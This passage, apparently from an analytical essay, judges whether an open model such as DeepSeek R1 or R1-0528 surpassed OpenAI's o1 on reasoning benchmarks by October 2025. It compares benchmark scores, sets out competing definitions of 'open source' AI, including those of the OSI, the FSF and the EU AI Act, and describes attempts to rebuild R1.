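The forecast more naturally refers to the full o1, because that model was named "OpenAI o1" and the slide showed its score. It is less clear whether Benaich and Chalmers should be held to the scores they could see in October 2024 or to those of the model OpenAI eventually sold. The forecast says that an open model "surpasses" o1, and a reader in 2025 would naturally check that against the o1 then on sale, which R1 tied.

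### What else arrived before the deadline

Any open model released by 10 October 2025 could have made the forecast come true, not just R1. DeepSeek's updated version, R1-0528, did so most clearly. It came out on 28 May 2025 with the same design and size as R1 but more training in reasoning.

Artificial Analysis gave R1-0528 a score of 68, six points above o1 and two below OpenAI's o3. R1-0528 scored 21 points higher than the original R1 on AIME 2024, 15 higher on LiveCodeBench and 10 higher on GPQA Diamond. The GPQA Diamond gain matters most because R1 had trailed every version of o1 in science. Adding those 10 points to DeepSeek's figure for R1 gives about 81, above o1-1217's 75.7. R1-0528 improved partly by thinking longer, using 40% more tokens than R1 on the same tests.

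R1-0528 still didn't beat o1 on every benchmark. It scored 21.2% on ARC-AGI-1, according to ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*. That is about level with o1 at its low setting and well below the 31% and 35% o1 reached with more reasoning time. But the forecast required a win "across a range" of benchmarks, not on all of them, and a six-point lead on an index of seven benchmarks fits that wording well.

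Other open-weight models add little to the case. Alibaba's Qwen3 235B, released in spring 2025, scored lower than R1-0528 on the Artificial Analysis index. OpenAI released its own open-weight reasoning models, gpt-oss, in August 2025, but an OpenAI model is hardly an alternative to o1 in the ordinary sense.

It is probably too late to compare R1 and o1 with a new test. R1 is still available to download, but only OpenAI can decide whether o1 keeps running. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a list of models due for retirement, gives 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for o1-1217. OpenAI had already shut down o1-preview on 28 July 2025, before Benaich graded the forecast. By November 2026, OpenAI no longer listed o1 among its upcoming shutdowns, which suggests that the shutdown went ahead. *Model Deprecations and Retirements*, from the cloud provider Core42, shows that the company had planned to keep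 the model until 19 November, and that date has passed too. OpenAI sometimes sells customers dedicated access to a retired model. Without that, researchers would have to rely on answers saved while o1 was still running.

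## Is R1 open source?

Benaich and Chalmers used the term "open source" in their forecast without defining it, though they knew it was disputed. On slide 16 of the same deck, under the heading "But how 'open' are 'open source' models?", they report that some researchers consider the term misleading because it can cover very different practices on weights, datasets, licences and access.

R1 is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its weights. People can also modify it and sell what they make. But it does not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI, because DeepSeek has not published its training code or enough information about its training data.

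The slide names no researchers, but its wording closely resembles that of *Rethinking open source generative AI* (2024). In that paper, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, language scientists at Radboud University in the Netherlands, graded 40 text models and six image models as open, partial or closed on 14 aspects of openness. They found that many supposedly open models were "open weight" at best. Nature's *Not all ‘open source’ AI models are actually open* (2024) includes a table from their study. In it, BloomZ, from the BigScience research collaboration, is fully open on all five aspects shown, while Meta's Llama 3 is fully open on none.

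Liesenfeld and Dingemanse call this practice open-washing, where a company benefits from the reputation of open source while withholding the information outsiders need to examine its model. They warned against judging openness by the licence alone, because a company could put an approved licence on its weights, which are the hardest part of a model to understand, and keep the rest secret. Seven months later DeepSeek did roughly that with R1, although it also published an unusually detailed paper.

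### What DeepSeek released

In its release note, DeepSeek called R1 a "fully open-source model". This is what the company made public:

| Part | Did DeepSeek release it? |
|---|---|
| Weights | Yes, for R1, R1-Zero and V3-Base |
| Licence | MIT, for R1's code and weights |
| Code for running the model | Yes |
| Code for training the model | No |
| Training data | No, only its size and a general description |
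| Documentation | Detailed papers and a partly completed model card |

The MIT licence is short and permissive. According to the DeepSeek-R1 model card, people may use the model commercially, modify it and train other models on its answers.

DeepSeek originally released the weights of V3, the model family that R1 came from, under its own, stricter licence. The copy of that licence in ScanCode LicenseDB forbids certain uses and requires anyone who builds on the model to pass the same bans on to their own users. DeepSeek could presumably release R1 without these bans because it owned V3. It later released a version of V3 under the MIT licence too.

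Two of the six smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 also carry restrictions, because DeepSeek built them on Llama. Meta's licence restricts Llama's use in applications with more than 700 million users, as SiliconANGLE (2024) reported. DeepSeek built the other four on Alibaba's Qwen models, which have the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The restrictions on the smaller models don't affect the forecast much, since the best of the six averaged 72.6% on AIME 2024, below the full o1's 79.2%.

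The biggest gap is in the data. In December 2025, the *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, from CRFM, a Stanford University centre that studies large AI models, scored R1 on a long list of questions, each worth one point. R1 earned points for its weights, architecture and hardware, but none for training code. It earned five points on the 20 questions about data, including points for disclosing the amount of data and the general methods of filtering it. It earned none on the questions about which public datasets, web crawler or licensed sources DeepSeek used.

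Even DeepSeek's general description of its training data is unclear. The company says it trained V3-Base only on web pages and e-books, but a broader disclosure about its models also mentions proprietary datasets obtained under contract. Blankvoort and Dingemanse (2025), who assessed R1 for the European Open Source AI Index five days after its release, suggest a commercial reason for the secrecy. If DeepSeek's main advantage is carefully selected data, it can safely publish its methods as long as it keeps the data secret.

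DeepSeek released more software after R1. A thread about DeepSeek-R1 on the Open Source Initiative's forum lists several tools, including a library that helps chips communicate while they train a mixture-of-experts model. The tools are useful to other developers, but they aren't the code that trained R1.

### The Open Source Initiative's definition

The Open Source Initiative has maintained the standard definition of open-source software since 1998. It published its first definition for AI on 28 October 2024, according to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0* (2025). That was 18 days after the forecast.

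The Open Source Initiative requires a developer to release the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system". The developer must list the public data and where to find it, list any data that others can obtain or buy, and describe any data it can't share.

R1 meets the Open Source Initiative's requirement for weights, but not its requirements for code and data information. The weights alone don't qualify as "open source weights" either, because the Initiative requires the same code and data information for those.

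The Open Source Initiative doesn't rule on individual AI systems, so R1 has no official verdict. However, the Open Data Initiative's *If DeepSeek wants to be a real disruptor* (2025) reports that an analyst for the Open Source Initiative confirmed that DeepSeek's model falls short of being open source.

The case for this definition starts from the fact that open source software gives outsiders the same power to change a program as the people who wrote it. The Open Source Initiative explains in *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* that volunteers who helped draft it judged training and data-processing code more important for changing a model than the data itself. The definition also allows for data that developers can't legally share. For example, a hospital can't publish its patients' records, but it can describe them well enough for another hospital to build a similar dataset.

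The requirement was public before the forecast, which weakens the objection that it's unfair to judge the forecast by a definition that came out afterwards. The Open Source Initiative's *Explaining the concept of Data information* discusses a public draft from earlier in 2024 that already required enough information to recreate an equivalent system. Benaich and Chalmers could have adopted or rejected that draft but did neither.

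### Does the data itself have to be public?

Some critics think the Initiative asks for too little. In *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"*, on his blog Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier argues that training data is a neural network's source code, because "it's how the model gets programmed". On this view, describing the data without releasing it does not make a model open source. R1 also fails this test. Zoë Kooyman of the Free Software Foundation told Truthdig, in *Toward a People's AI*, that DeepSeek's model is "nonfree" because nobody can truly study or modify it without the data and code.

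The Initiative replies that data and source code work differently. Programmers can reliably rebuild the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, from its source code, but even a language model's developers struggle to reproduce the model from the same data. The Initiative also expects that requiring all data to be public would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche.

This answer works well for modifying a model but less well for studying it. With the training data, for example, outsiders could check whether contamination explains R1's lead over o1 on MATH-500. With a full list of the public sources, they could check at least part of the data. DeepSeek has provided neither, so it is also harder to tell whether R1 really surpassed o1.

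### Are weights and a free licence enough?

Many people who use these models would call R1 open source. In a LessWrong discussion, *open weights open source*, one commenter argues that people who want to modify a model want its weights, along with code for training and running it. Training a similar model from scratch costs vastly more and isn't a modification. By this standard, most Chinese models are open source, but Llama models aren't, because of their licence.

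Developers have built on DeepSeek's weights without its data. The European index lists Cogito, which starts from V3-Base, and Skywork-OR1, which starts from one of the distilled R1 models. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own machines, reports that members know the data and code are missing but care more about usefulness and control.

Another commenter on LessWrong replied with a comparison to ordinary software. If a programmer spends $100,000 compiling a program and shares only the finished file, that file isn't open source just because compiling it again would be expensive.

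Model weights are only partly like a compiled program. Both are very hard to read, but a compiled program is also hard to change without its source code, whereas fine-tuning changes a model's weights directly and often cheaply. A developer can train R1 to behave differently without being able to find out which texts caused the original behaviour.

Other classifications use several grades of openness, which avoids the argument. The analyst firm RedMonk reserves "Open Weights AI" for models that come with only their weights and code, both under an approved licence, a description that fits R1 well. According to Why Try AI's *Just How Open Is "Open-Source" AI?*, R1 reaches only the lowest of three classes in the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework, but that class still counts as an "open model".

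Benaich and Chalmers probably had the looser meaning in mind. On slide 15, just before their warning, they call Llama 3.1 405B an "open model", although Meta keeps its training data private and Llama's licence is more restrictive than R1's. If Llama was open enough for them, R1 was too. The evidence isn't conclusive, because they wrote "open model" on that slide but "open source" in the forecast.

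### The European exemption

The European Union had a legal test for open-source models before the forecast. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, exempts developers of such models from some duties, mainly preparing detailed technical documentation. To qualify, a developer must use a free and open-source licence and publish the model's weights, architecture and usage information. The developer doesn't have to publish the training data or training code, but must still provide a summary of the training content and a copyright policy.

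In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission explained which licences count as open source. A licence can't limit people to research or non-commercial use, or restrict companies above a certain number of users. R1's MIT licence has neither restriction, but Llama's 700-million-user limit is a problem under the second rule.

The exemption doesn't extend to models with "systemic risk", meaning models powerful enough to cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes such a risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb puts the number at six times the weights in use for each token, times the number of tokens. For V3-Base that gives

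6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

R1's later training added about 5% to the chip hours, so the total is roughly a third of the threshold. R1 therefore probably meets the European test, unless the Commission decides on other grounds that it poses a systemic risk.

The argument for this leniency is that developers can't control how others use a model they share freely. *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) explains that the Act limits these developers' duties in order to protect them from downstream risks. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse saw an "alarming exemption" in a draft of the Act from February 2024 and feared that companies would claim to be open so that they could disclose less. Their objection is serious, but it also confirms that a model can qualify as open source in Europe while its data stays private.

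### Trying to rebuild R1

Soon after R1 came out, engineers at Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing AI models, began Open-R1, a project to build a copy of R1 and publish every component, including the data. According to a news report that the forum user randomname reposted, the engineers objected to DeepSeek's "black box" approach. Leandro von Werra, Hugging Face's head of research, was one of the project's leaders.

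DeepSeek's paper gave them the method, and V3-Base's weights were available as a starting point. But they didn't have DeepSeek's training code, the questions it used for reinforcement learning or its roughly 800,000 fine-tuning examples. They had to write or collect substitutes for all of these.

The easiest first step was to distil R1 into a smaller model, which the MIT licence allows. Distillation can produce a good open dataset and a capable model, but it doesn't reproduce the process that created R1. The smaller model may also pick up R1's mistakes without any sign of where they came from.

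V3-Base is an even bigger obstacle, because only DeepSeek knows which texts it used to train the model, so nobody else can repeat the training. If a team collected its own texts and got a weaker model, it couldn't easily tell whether the data or the code caused the difference. The Open Source Initiative adds that without the training code or copies of the model from earlier in its training, auditors can't work out when a bias appeared.

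### Did a fully open model beat o1 in time?

Under a strict reading of "open source", the forecast required a model with public weights, code and training data to beat o1 by 10 October 2025. The model didn't have to be R1, but probably no model met these conditions.

Five model families passed when volunteers tried out the Initiative's definition in 2024: Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5. None of the models they examined was a reasoning model or close to o1 in capability. The most promising family was OLMo, from the American non-profit Ai2, which Blankvoort and Dingemanse treat as the standard for openness. Ai2 later added a reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think, but released it in November 2025, too late for the forecast regardless of its scores.

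Two other projects published much of their work before the deadline. OpenThoughts released large collections of reasoning examples and the models it trained on them. K2-Think, a reasoning model from the United Arab Emirates, appeared in September 2025, and its developers reported a higher score than o1's on AIME 2024. But both projects started from Qwen2.5 models, whose training data Alibaba hasn't published. Because most of what the projects' models learned came from undisclosed texts, they fail the strict reading, and they fail the Initiative's definition too.

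If a fully open model has beaten o1 across a range of reasoning benchmarks, it most likely did so in November 2025 or later.
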